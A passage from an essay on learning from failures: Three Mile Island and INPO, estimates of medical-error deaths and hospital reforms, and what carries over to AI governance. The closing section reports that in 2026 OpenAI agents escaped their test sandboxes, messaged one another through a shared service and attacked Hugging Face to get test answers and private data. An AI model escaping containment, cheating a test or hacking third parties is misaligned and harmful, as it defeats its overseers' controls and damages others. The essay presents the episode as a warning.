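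Morone and Woodhouse considered other explanations for the good record, including luck and harm that had not yet emerged. Delayed harm is a more troubling explanation now, because the greenhouse effect was one of their five subjects and the world has warmed considerably since 1988. The lack of catastrophe by then was partly due to effects that had yet to appear. Their standard is also generous, since they did not count asbestos as a catastrophe even though it had already killed many workers. Their book is good evidence that regulators often act on foresight, but weaker evidence that foresight kept people safe.

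### What the record supports

The cases suggest that disasters can speed up reform and that they affect its content, but the reforms often draw on proposals people had already prepared. Some disasters lead to very little reform. Industries also reform without a disaster, most easily when specialists can explain or demonstrate how the harm would happen, and when those who must change their behaviour lose little or gain something by it. Visible damage has mattered more where powerful companies would bear a large cost to prevent a danger that is still theoretical, as the makers of CFCs believed they would.

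Researchers could test this properly by starting from warnings instead of accidents. For example, they could take every serious danger that scientific academies and safety agencies listed in 1970 and record whether anyone acted on it, whether they did so before or after harm, and what happened if nobody acted. The sample would then include false alarms and successful prevention as well as disasters. Morone and Woodhouse came closest to this design, but they studied only five technologies and chose them with some knowledge of how things had turned out.

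A second test would be to list every safety rule an agency issued over several decades, including technical ones that got no press coverage, and compare the rate of new rules in the years after a disaster with the rate at other times. Finding an accident before each rule would not be enough, because in a large country some accident will have preceded almost every rule.

Comparing countries would help separate the effect of suffering a disaster from the effect of knowing about one. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children in some countries and very few in the United States, yet Congress changed the law within a year of the first reports reaching the American public. If countries that had only read about a disaster usually reformed as quickly as those that had suffered it, deaths at home would matter less than people usually assume, and a well-documented failure elsewhere might be enough to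 prompt reform.

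## Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

A failure at one site can protect others only if somebody passes on the lesson. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. The operators misread their instruments and interfered with the emergency cooling. The mistake had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence of events wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

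### The warnings before the accident

The same company, Babcock & Wilcox, supplied the reactor systems at both plants. One of its senior engineers studied the 1977 event and warned in a memorandum that at full power the operators' mistake could well have uncovered and damaged the core, which holds the fuel. He strongly urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, found that the engineer had written the memorandum 13 months before the accident and that heeding it could have prevented the accident.

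In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, also pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, questioned how operators would respond to the confusing readings. His report reached Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978, and the company took nine months to reply. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC warned the electricity companies that ran the reactors.

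Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers about those failures either. One stuck at Three Mile Island about a year before the accident. After that near miss, the plant added an indicator light to the control room, but the light helped cause the accident because it showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

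The Kemeny Commission called the general problem a lack of "closure". People raised safety questions and sometimes studied them, but nobody made sure the answers reached those who needed them. At Three Mile Island, analysts without nuclear training screened the reports from other plants, and their summaries could take months to reach the training department. That department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere.

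The episode supports one premise in the case for learning from failures, that small failures come before large ones. Engineers noticed the small failure and traced it to its cause, but what they learned did not spread beyond a few organisations. Understanding the failure did not ensure that anyone acted on it.

Engineers had also identified the danger by calculation before the valve stuck at Davis-Besse. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. This method estimates how likely an accident is by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. If a valve sticks once in every 100 openings and operators misread the situation one time in ten, both failures will happen about once in every 1,000 openings, provided they are independent. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study,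 a three-year, $3 million project that worked through many such chains of failures.

His team found that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks that engineers designed plants to withstand, and could have the same consequences. It also found that operator error made up a large part of the risk. By 1979 American reactors had run for a combined total of more than 400 years. The Kemeny Commission calculated from the study's figures that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island should have been expected in that time.

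Yet the NRC made no systematic use of the study when it reviewed reactor designs. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, an account by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, partly explains why. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had wanted the study to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. The study's summary presented low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. An outside panel praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disowned the summary two months before the accident. Critics were right about the overall odds, which nobody could estimate well. The study's account of how accidents would begin was more reliable, but its promoters had made it easy to dismiss that account along with the odds.

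### The accident of 28 March 1979

At four in the morning, a malfunction outside the reactor raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The relief valve opened, as it should have, but did not close again. The operators took the indicator light to mean that the valve had closed, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators had learned to worry about filling the system completely with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

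Much of the core lost its cover of water and overheated. Engineers who examined the wreckage years later found that about half the core had melted. But very little of the dangerous radioactive material reached the public. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's main cooling loop.

The Kemeny Commission reported an estimate that radiation from the accident would cause an average of 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles. A standard formula for rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution, turns that average into the probability of *k* deaths:

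*P*(*k*) = e^(−0.7) × 0.7^*k* / *k*!

This gives roughly a 50% chance of no deaths, 35% of one and 12% of two. The main health effect was severe but short-lived mental distress. The financial damage was much larger, estimated at $1 billion to $1.86 billion even if the owner could repair the reactor, and the reactor never ran again.

The industry could learn from this accident with so little harm to health because engineers had already put the reactor inside a strong containment building. The Kemeny Commission calculated that even if the fuel had melted through the reactor vessel, the building and the rock beneath it would probably have held most of the radioactivity, though it warned that it could not be certain. The best-known American example of learning from a nuclear accident therefore depended on precautions that engineers took before any accident of this kind had happened.

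### How belief became conviction

Other investigators blamed the operators. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the event would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it also examined why they had not. It found that their training paid too little attention to serious accidents, their written procedures were confusing, and their control room was not designed for emergencies. The commission concluded that these deficiencies made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable".

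The Kemeny Commission traced many of these deficiencies to the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough. After years of operation without any evidence that the plants had hurt a member of the public, that belief "grew into a conviction" (Kemeny Commission). Engineers and regulators had studied the largest pipe breaks carefully and assumed that a plant able to survive those could survive anything smaller. But large breaks happen so fast that machines have to respond, while small leaks develop slowly enough for people to make mistakes. Safety officials had treated the operators only as an additional protection. One NRC director used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes while explaining this to the commission.

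Having many rules made the problem worse, because companies put immense effort into complying with the NRC's regulations and took compliance as proof of safety. The relief valve did not count as "safety-related" under the regulations, so the plant did not apply its quality checks to it. Licence applicants had to analyse only accidents that began with a single failure, and operators were not trained for two independent failures at once.

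The nuclear industry before the accident was at the calculative stage of Hudson's ladder. It had elaborate systems and trusted them too much. The commission wanted companies and regulators to treat nuclear power as inherently dangerous and to keep asking whether their safeguards were sufficient, an attitude close to chronic unease.

Investigators made this diagnosis after the accident, and they examined one plant rather than the whole industry. Similar attitudes may have prevailed at plants that never had a serious accident, so "inevitable" is too strong. Engineers had written down their warnings before the accident, however, so hindsight cannot explain them.

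### Hostages of each other

The NRC responded with new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans, and eventually stationed at least two of its inspectors at every plant. The electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and by the end of 1980 every American company that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million a year, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). It circulated reports of failures among its members, which Babcock & Wilcox had neglected to do, and accredited their training programmes. The number of full-scale control room simulators at American nuclear companies rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

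INPO relied mainly on inspections. Teams of about 20 people visited each plant, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, and INPO then graded every plant at a conference of the companies' chief executives. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) describes the system from a former nuclear executive's point of view. The industry lent staff to the inspection teams, so people who ran reactors examined other companies' reactors. They judged plants against a standard of excellence instead of the legal minimum. The detailed reports stayed confidential, which made it safer for a company to be candid but kept the public from checking the results.

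When a plant did badly, its chief executive had to face other executives who knew about it. If the problems continued, INPO could take them to the company's board, and INPO's pressure could lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership. The rating also affected the company's insurance premiums and coverage. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, but a review by senior executives expanded it.

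The public was unlikely to distinguish careful owners from careless ones, so companies accepted INPO's oversight because an accident at any plant would damage all of them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, named for this shared risk, describes INPO as a surprisingly successful case of self-regulation through communal pressure. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a national commission used the same reasoning to recommend a similar body for oil companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's statement that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

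But INPO always worked alongside a government regulator, the NRC, so a company that ignored its peers still had to answer to the government. In the late 1980s the NRC kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling warned that self-policing could supplement government regulation but not replace it.

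### Whether the plants became safer

American plants have not had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island, but such accidents are so rare that their absence proves little. David and colleagues therefore studied unplanned outages, which are more common and occur when a malfunction forces a plant to stop. Most of these outages begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to halt the nuclear reaction. Scrams put heavy stress on equipment, and another failure during one can turn a small malfunction into a serious accident.

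The study covered 47 plants from 1976 to 1991. In that time they had 5,349 operating spells, meaning periods of running between one outage and the next. Simple counts of outages would have misled the researchers, because plants spent more time shut down after the accident and because the risk is highest just after a restart. They used a model in which the risk of an unplanned outage after *t* days of running is

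*h*(*t*) = *λ*₀(*t*) × exp(*α* + *xβ*)

Here *λ*₀(*t*) is the pattern of risk over time that all the plants share. The term *xβ* adjusts for circumstances such as the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous outage. Each plant has its own *α* in each period, and a fall in *α* means the plant has become less likely to stop unexpectedly under comparable conditions.

| Period | Average change in *α* since 1976–79 | Mean risk, with 1976–79 as 1 | 95% range |
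|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–85 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 1986–91 | −0.67 | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.56 |

Mean risk had fallen by 20% in the first period after the accident and by 49% in the second. The largest reductions came at the riskiest plants. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest. No plant's risk rose significantly between the first and last periods.

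The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because the reforms applied to every American plant, leaving no comparison group. David and colleagues point out that plants usually improve quickly when new and more slowly later, whereas these improved fastest in their second decade. That pattern fits reforms that took years to complete, such as new training programmes and control rooms. But it could also reflect Chernobyl, because the study's final period began in the year of that accident, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two accidents. Companies also had a commercial motive, since fewer unplanned outages saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity at the 27 plants with significant improvements.

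The researchers also cite the improvement at the worst plants, which the NRC and INPO had probably singled out for attention. Some of those plants may just have been unlucky in the 1970s and returned to normal. David and colleagues reject this explanation because plants that had been lucky should then have got worse, and the best plants did not. But if every plant was improving at the same time, that improvement could have offset a lucky plant's decline. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence for the reforms than they suggest, although luck would not explain why the average fell by half.

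Management seems to have mattered. Eleven sites in the study had more than one reactor, and at ten of them the reactors performed alike. Performance varied much more among reactors of similar design and age that had different owners. This supports the Kemeny Commission's view that the basic problems lay with people and organisations.

The most serious weakness is that the measure, the risk of an unplanned outage, can miss a dangerous flaw that has not yet caused outages. Before the 1979 accident, the plant with the lowest risk among all 47 was Three Mile Island's other reactor. It had the same valve flaw as the reactor that had the accident, but the flaw had not yet caused outages there.

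Later figures are consistent with the 1996 study. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* (2009) compares 1985 with 2007. Automatic reactor scrams fell from more than 500 a year to about 50, and significant events fell from almost 2.5 per plant to 0.1. Significant events include damaged safety equipment and shutdowns with complications. The comparison starts six years after Three Mile Island, so it leaves out any earlier changes, but it shows that the improvement continued for a long time.

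### Whether vigilance lasted

In March 2002, workers making repairs at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, discovered a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant had been leaking for years, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February after the owner objected.

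INPO and the NRC's inspectors were both supposed to catch problems like the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The industry's averages would not have revealed it either. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022), the average number of significant events a year had stayed at almost zero for more than 25 years, including the period of the corrosion. With about 100 reactors in the country, one reactor can come close to a serious accident without changing the average much.

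Critics believe that the government had relaxed its oversight by then. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the Republican Congress elected in 1994 threatened to cut the NRC's staff by almost half, and how the agency's fines then dropped sharply. The article also cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, which counted 14 near misses at American plants in 2010. Fines may have fallen because inspectors had become lenient or because companies were breaking fewer rules. Davis-Besse makes the first explanation more believable, at least for that plant. It is also an example of the relapse that Hudson warned can follow good figures.

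E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join INPO, although every established American company with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Wilkins' *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* reports that only one of nine startups had joined. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to do so (Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026)). Membership is voluntary, and the NRC relies on INPO for part of its oversight of training, so a company that stays out may leave a gap that the government has not planned to fill. The startups have as much to lose from another company's accident as the older companies do, but they did not exist in 1979 and have not experienced such an accident.

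### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on governing AI. Many concern weapons, treaties and international agencies, but a newer group draws on domestic regulation of nuclear safety. These newer works call for developers to show that they are keeping risks below preset limits, and for regulators to have real technical expertise. One of them, by Ortega, proposes that AI companies decide in advance which kinds of event they must report. This would address part of what went wrong after Davis-Besse, if someone were also required to make sure each report led to a decision.

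Hatz finds this group optimistic, but her selection favours works that find the analogy useful, because she left out those that made no recommendations for AI. She accepts that the two technologies differ greatly, but argues that even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can be instructive. An example is the secrecy of the atomic bomb project, which Soviet spies penetrated. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from it that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals close behind would leave them little time to do it.

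The reforms that followed Three Mile Island would be hard for the AI industry to copy, mainly because they took so long. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safe operation of today's reactors to decades of work, including extensive trial and error. In the outage study, most of the improvement came more than six years after the accident. Reactors run for decades, so the lessons still applied to the same machines when companies adopted them. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times in four years, so an AI industry that learned as slowly as the nuclear industry would be correcting faults in systems it no longer used.

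INPO may be easier to imitate. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines nuclear power and aviation and concludes that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing AI. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Akhil Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI companies are also hostages of one another, and asks whether they can act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

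But he also describes a different kind of dependence, in which one AI company pushes ahead recklessly and the others may feel compelled to follow. Nuclear companies had little reason to copy a careless neighbour, because in 1979 most of them were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. They could also send experts into one another's plants without giving away much of commercial value. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. They have reason to restrain the most reckless company because they fear sharing the blame for an accident, but they also have reason to imitate it because they fear falling behind.

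Companies that compete can still cooperate on safety, as airlines do. But airlines and nuclear companies began cooperating after accidents that the public could see, and under government agencies that could ground an aircraft or close a plant. Bhardwaj is asking AI companies to build something like INPO before they have had an accident like Three Mile Island. The nuclear startups' reluctance suggests that this will be hard, and that a purely voluntary body might miss the companies that most need inspecting.

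The AI industry would also need a way to limit the damage while it learned from failures. At Three Mile Island, the containment building limited the damage even though the operators did not understand what was happening. The nearest equivalent for an AI model under development is a secure test environment, but OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in 2026.

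## Preventable deaths in healthcare and the reforms after 1999

The accident at Three Mile Island transformed American nuclear power, although its radiation probably killed no more than two people. Hospitals harmed far more people over many decades without any comparable event. Patients died one at a time, in different hospitals, and most had already been ill, so deaths caused by mistakes could easily be attributed to disease.

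A committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific advisory body, tried to measure this harm. Its report, *To Err Is Human* (1999), also examined why the public demanded so little of hospitals. Airline safety received much more public attention, even though a passenger's chance of dying on a domestic jet flight was about one in eight million. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people at once, while most people heard about medical mistakes as anecdotes, often from a friend or relative, and tended to blame the individual doctor or nurse. In one poll, 75% of respondents thought it would be very effective to stop health workers with bad records from treating patients.

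Hospital managers often knew little more about errors than the public did. Staff had reason to keep quiet about them because a patient's lawyers might obtain whatever staff wrote down. The Institute of Medicine cited one teaching hospital where drugs had harmed 54 patients in the units under study, but staff had reported only three of the cases.

### Where 44,000 to 98,000 came from

The committee estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It based this estimate entirely on two earlier studies in which reviewers searched patients' records for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. The Harvard Medical Practice Study covered more than 30,000 patients discharged from 51 hospitals in New York State in 1984. The other covered 15,000 patients in Colorado and Utah in 1992.

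| | New York | Colorado and Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of adverse events that were preventable | 58% | 53% |
| Share of adverse events that led to death | 13.6% | 6.6% |

The committee scaled these results up to the 33.6 million admissions to American hospitals in 1997. The New York rates produce the upper figure:

33.6 million × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000

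The same calculation for Colorado and Utah gives about 34,000 deaths, fewer than the committee's lower figure of 44,000. It would give 44,000 if 68% of the fatal events had been preventable instead of 53%. But *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000), a review of the committee's sources, could not establish how the committee had reached its lower figure, and judged the methods behind the upper figure "highly subjective".

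The underlying studies, which set out to measure how often medical care injures patients, also had no explicit method for deciding whether an injury caused a later death, according to *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016). The paper describes an intensive care patient with failing organs. Doctors give him an antibiotic despite a past allergic reaction to it, and he develops a rash. They change the drug, but he dies of organ failure a week later. The rash was preventable, but the mistake probably did not kill him.

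Very sick patients are more likely both to suffer adverse events and to die anyway, which can make adverse events look deadlier than they are. *The impact of adverse events in the intensive care unit* cites a drug trial in which patients who received the wrong dose did worse than other patients, even when the "drug" was a placebo. Reviewers also know how each case ended, which can influence whether they see an error in it.

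### Why other estimates are so different

Later estimates range from 5,000 deaths a year to 440,000. The lowest comes from Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, who asked doctors to review 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. The doctors judged 6% of the deaths probably or definitely preventable, and Hayward and Hofer put the national total at 5,000 to 15,000, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter published a reply pointing out that 6% was close to the Harvard study's 8% (APSF 2001). Much of the disagreement seems to come from Hayward and Hofer's later estimate of how many of these patients would have lived another three months with better care.

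Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues pooled eight studies of 12,503 hospital deaths and found that 3.1% were preventable, which would mean about 22,000 a year in the United States. About 7,000 of those would be among patients who could otherwise have expected to live more than three months. Both American totals are extrapolations, because the pooled studies came from Canada and Europe (Medical Xpress, *Estimates of preventable hospital deaths are too high, new study shows*, 2020). Better data would not settle whether to count an error that shortens a dying patient's life by a few weeks, because that depends on how a preventable death is defined.

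At the other extreme, Makary and Daniel (2016) averaged four earlier estimates and put the toll at 251,454 deaths a year, which would make medical error the third leading cause of death in the country. Shojania and Dixon-Woods found that one of the four estimates was based on 14 deaths among 2,341 admissions in North Carolina. Applying that rate to 33.6 million admissions gives about 200,000 deaths. Because the sample included so few deaths, the true figure could be anywhere from about 110,000 to 340,000, even if the reviewers judged every case correctly and North Carolina was typical. Another of the four implied that more than half of all deaths in American hospitals were preventable.

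The estimate of 440,000 came from a similar analysis by a researcher named James. He doubled a core estimate of 210,000 to allow for harm missing from the records, then added 20,000 for missed diagnoses.

Reviewers who set out to judge whether particular deaths were preventable have typically found that 1% to 3% were, and the largest such study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite found 3.6%. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so 3.6% would be roughly 25,000 deaths a year, or about 480 a week. This is probably the most credible figure, because the reviewers were at least judging whether the deaths themselves were preventable.

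### How scattered deaths became news

The first good measurement, which the Harvard researchers published in 1991, changed little. The *New York Times* covered it, but interest soon faded. AlterNet's *Killer Care* suggests that this was because the researchers had not calculated a national total. Doctors polled in that period believed that errors killed fewer than 5,000 patients a year.

The death of one patient, Betsy Lehman, attracted much more attention. Lehman, a 39-year-old health columnist at the *Boston Globe*, died on 3 December 1994 while being treated for breast cancer at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. She had received four times the maximum safe dose of a chemotherapy drug, and at least a dozen doctors, nurses and pharmacists had missed the mistake over four days, the Roanoke Times reported. Her obituary attributed her death to complications of the cancer. Clerks found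 the overdose months later during a routine review of records, according to The Health Care Blog, and the *Globe* put the story on its front page in March 1995.

In *Organizational Change in the Face of Highly Public Errors*, Conway and Weingart (2005), two of Dana-Farber's leaders, count 28 front-page headlines over three years. State officials, licensing boards and the body that accredits hospitals all investigated. The hospital began to supervise trainee doctors more closely, told nurses to double-check orders for high doses, and built an electronic system for ordering chemotherapy. By 2004 it could report eight years and more than 800,000 doses without a death or serious injury from a chemotherapy error. The record is impressive, but it comes from the hospital's own incident reports, and its staff had failed to notice Lehman's overdose for months.

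Millenson argues in *December 1994* that Lehman's death also helped the Institute of Medicine's figures make an impression. According to him, nobody would pay for a report on medical error, and potential supporters warned that it would undermine patients' confidence in their doctors. The institute saved money from its endowment for three years, then hired a public relations firm and asked journalists how to make the report compelling. The journalists suggested talking about "medical error" instead of "quality" and including victims and villains.

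Lucian Leape, a surgeon who had worked on the Harvard study and sat on the committee, attributed the report's success to "outrageous numbers" combined with the message that bad systems, not bad people, were to blame. In *Making Healthcare Safe* (2021), he recalls Americans' shock at learning that errors killed as many hospital patients as a jumbo jet crash every day. The comparison made thousands of unrelated deaths sound like the kind of disaster people were used to reacting to. Measurement therefore created much of the pressure for reform that an accident creates in other industries, but only after Lehman's death and with the help of publicists.

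Some people in the field defended the large numbers because they drew attention to a neglected problem. Shojania and Dixon-Woods reply that doctors will not trust a field that tells them their care causes a third of hospital deaths. They also warn that researchers cannot demonstrate progress if they keep changing what they count. After 16 years of effort, some researchers claimed the problem was five times larger than first announced.

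### Anaesthetists started earlier

Anaesthesia had begun its safety reforms about 15 years before the Institute of Medicine's report. In the 1980s, the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation promoted the use of human factors research, which studies how equipment and working conditions lead people into mistakes. The Institute reported that anaesthesia killed about two in every 10,000 patients in the early 1980s and about one in every 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. It credited better monitoring, agreed guidelines and other systematic ways of reducing errors. The figures imply a 40- to 60-fold improvement, but they come from different studies, some from other countries, so the true size is uncertain.

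These reforms were only partly proactive, since anaesthetics had already killed many patients. But anaesthetists looked for weaknesses in the design of their work and corrected them, without assuming that a careless colleague had caused each death. Their failures may also have been easier to see than those of other doctors, because an anaesthetic does not treat the patient's disease. Shojania and Dixon-Woods give a massive anaesthetic overdose as an example of an error that directly causes death.

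According to Leape, other doctors saw that their colleagues in the same hospitals had made anaesthesia dramatically safer, but did not follow their example. He thinks it took the shock of 1999 to start a wider movement.

### What the committee asked for

The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted to halve errors within five years. It called for a national centre for patient safety, mandatory reporting of serious harm to state governments, and confidential, voluntary reporting of lesser errors. President Clinton took executive action and called for mandatory reporting in the states, according to HealthDay. In 2005 Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which legally protected safety information that hospitals shared voluntarily. The act did not create a mandatory national system for reporting errors.

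Massachusetts created a state agency for patient safety in 2004 and named it after Betsy Lehman, according to the Betsy Lehman Center. Nationally, reformers changed accreditation standards, how hospitals were paid and how information technology was used. The use of computerised ordering systems, which can reduce medication errors by more than 40%, rose nearly sevenfold over about a decade, according to The Hospitalist.

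Nobody could say whether errors had halved by the committee's deadline, because the United States had no reliable national count to start from. According to Millenson, Donald Berwick, one of the report's lead authors, later admitted that "we didn't understand the massive power of habits."

### Whether hospitals became safer

The clearest success came from intensive care units in Michigan. Doctors often give very ill patients a central venous catheter, a tube that ends at or near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. The resulting infections may have killed up to 28,000 American intensive care patients a year. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, tested a programme based on five precautions that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended. Staff were to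 wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters in the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. They used a checklist of these precautions and, except in emergencies, stopped any colleague who skipped one. Each unit also received its own infection figures every month.

The analysis covered 103 units in 67 hospitals. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within 18 months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction. Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni (2010), in *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, found that the lower rates lasted another 18 months.

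The study had no comparison group, because every team wanted the programme and chose when to start. Forty-eight of the units supplied no figures from before the programme began, but the 53 units with complete records improved even more, by about 85%, so the missing figures probably do not explain the result. It is harder to know which part of the programme worked, because the units were adopting other safety measures at the same time. Pronovost told American Medical News (2007) that greater attention to infections, rather than the specific steps, might have been responsible.

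The Michigan hospitals could prevent these infections with existing knowledge. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits, although the federal agency recommended it. The researchers could measure progress because Congress had paid for a national infection surveillance system and hospitals employed trained staff who used its definitions. Pronovost and colleagues observed that most other safety problems had no similar means of measurement.

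Researchers who measured harm of every kind found much less progress. *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) examined a sample of 100 admissions per quarter from 2002 to 2007 across ten North Carolina hospitals. Nurses searched the records for signs that something might have gone wrong, such as a dose of an antidote. The study found about 25 instances of harm per 100 admissions, with no significant change over the six years. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement, but it would probably have detected a halving of the rate.

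National figures are more encouraging. Wang et al. (2014) studied more than 60,000 patients treated between 2005 and 2011 and found that harm became less common among those with heart attacks and heart failure, but not among those with pneumonia or those having surgery. PSQH's *Researchers Find Decreased In-Hospital Adverse Events from 2010 to 2019* describes a larger study of 244,542 patients in 3,156 hospitals, which tracked 21 kinds of harm, including drug reactions, infections and falls. Among heart attack patients, these events fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 discharges. The rates for heart failure, pneumonia and major surgery fell by 31% to 39%.

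Adjusted for changes in patients and hospitals, the risk in those four groups fell 5% to 7% a year. Halving errors in five years would have required a fall of about 13% a year. For all other conditions, the raw rate stayed at 70 events per 1,000 discharges from 2012 to 2019, and the adjusted risk fell only about 3% a year. The researchers cautioned that the trends did not definitely show that care had become safer. Federal officials have since said the pandemic may have reversed some of the gains, according to The Hospitalist.

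Broader counts still find a great deal of harm. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. It found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions and a preventable one in 6.8%, and judged one of the seven deaths preventable. The Harvard study's adverse event rate for 1984 was 3.7%, but the two rates can't be compared directly. The Harvard study used narrower criteria, as Fierce Healthcare notes, and counted only injuries that prolonged a patient's stay or left a disability at discharge.

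Federal inspectors provide a fairer comparison over time. They found that 27% of hospital patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, were harmed in October 2008. Ten years later the figure was about a quarter, according to ACP Hospitalist's *One quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients experienced harm* (2022). More of the later patients had several illnesses, which may hide some improvement. The inspectors also found that hospitals investigate few of these incidents and make improvements after even fewer, according to The Health Care Blog.

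Death certificates suggest a worse trend. *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients* (Oura and Sajantila, 2022) found that deaths attributed to adverse events rose by nearly 16% a year from 2014 to 2019. But doctors may have become more willing to record adverse events as a cause of death, and these were the underlying cause on only 0.24% of certificates from 1999 to 2019.

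These findings are compatible if hospitals mainly reduced the harms that somebody was already counting. The national study tracked a fixed list of 21 harms, and the Michigan programme targeted one that hospitals had measured for years. The inspectors and the Massachusetts researchers counted many other kinds of injury, for which a hospital might have neither figures nor an agreed remedy. If so, measurement drew attention to the problem but also limited which parts of it improved.

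### AI failures that nobody would notice singly

Some AI failures are probably also hard to detect from individual cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between car crashes and social media feeds illustrates this difficulty, and their example of Epic's sepsis tool is even closer to what happened with preventable deaths in hospitals. Each patient whose sepsis the tool missed was already seriously ill, so a doctor looking at one death would have had little reason to suspect the software. Researchers had to compare the tool's warnings with the records of many patients to find the fault.

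Society can survive failures of this kind and learn from them. But most of American medicine did not respond until eight years after the Harvard researchers published their count, and patients had been dying of errors long before anyone counted. An AI developer or regulator that waits for a visible accident may never learn of harm like this, even if it is widespread.

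## Whether early AI failures have changed practice

The AI failures that made headlines in 2026 were easier to recognise than the faults of a sepsis tool, and none is known to have killed anyone. They offer a first chance to check whether AI failures can serve as warnings without killing people, and whether developers and governments act on those warnings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, and without many of the safeguards it applies to the models its customers use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave one another messages in a software service they shared, and used the same service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to find answers to their test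 questions, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

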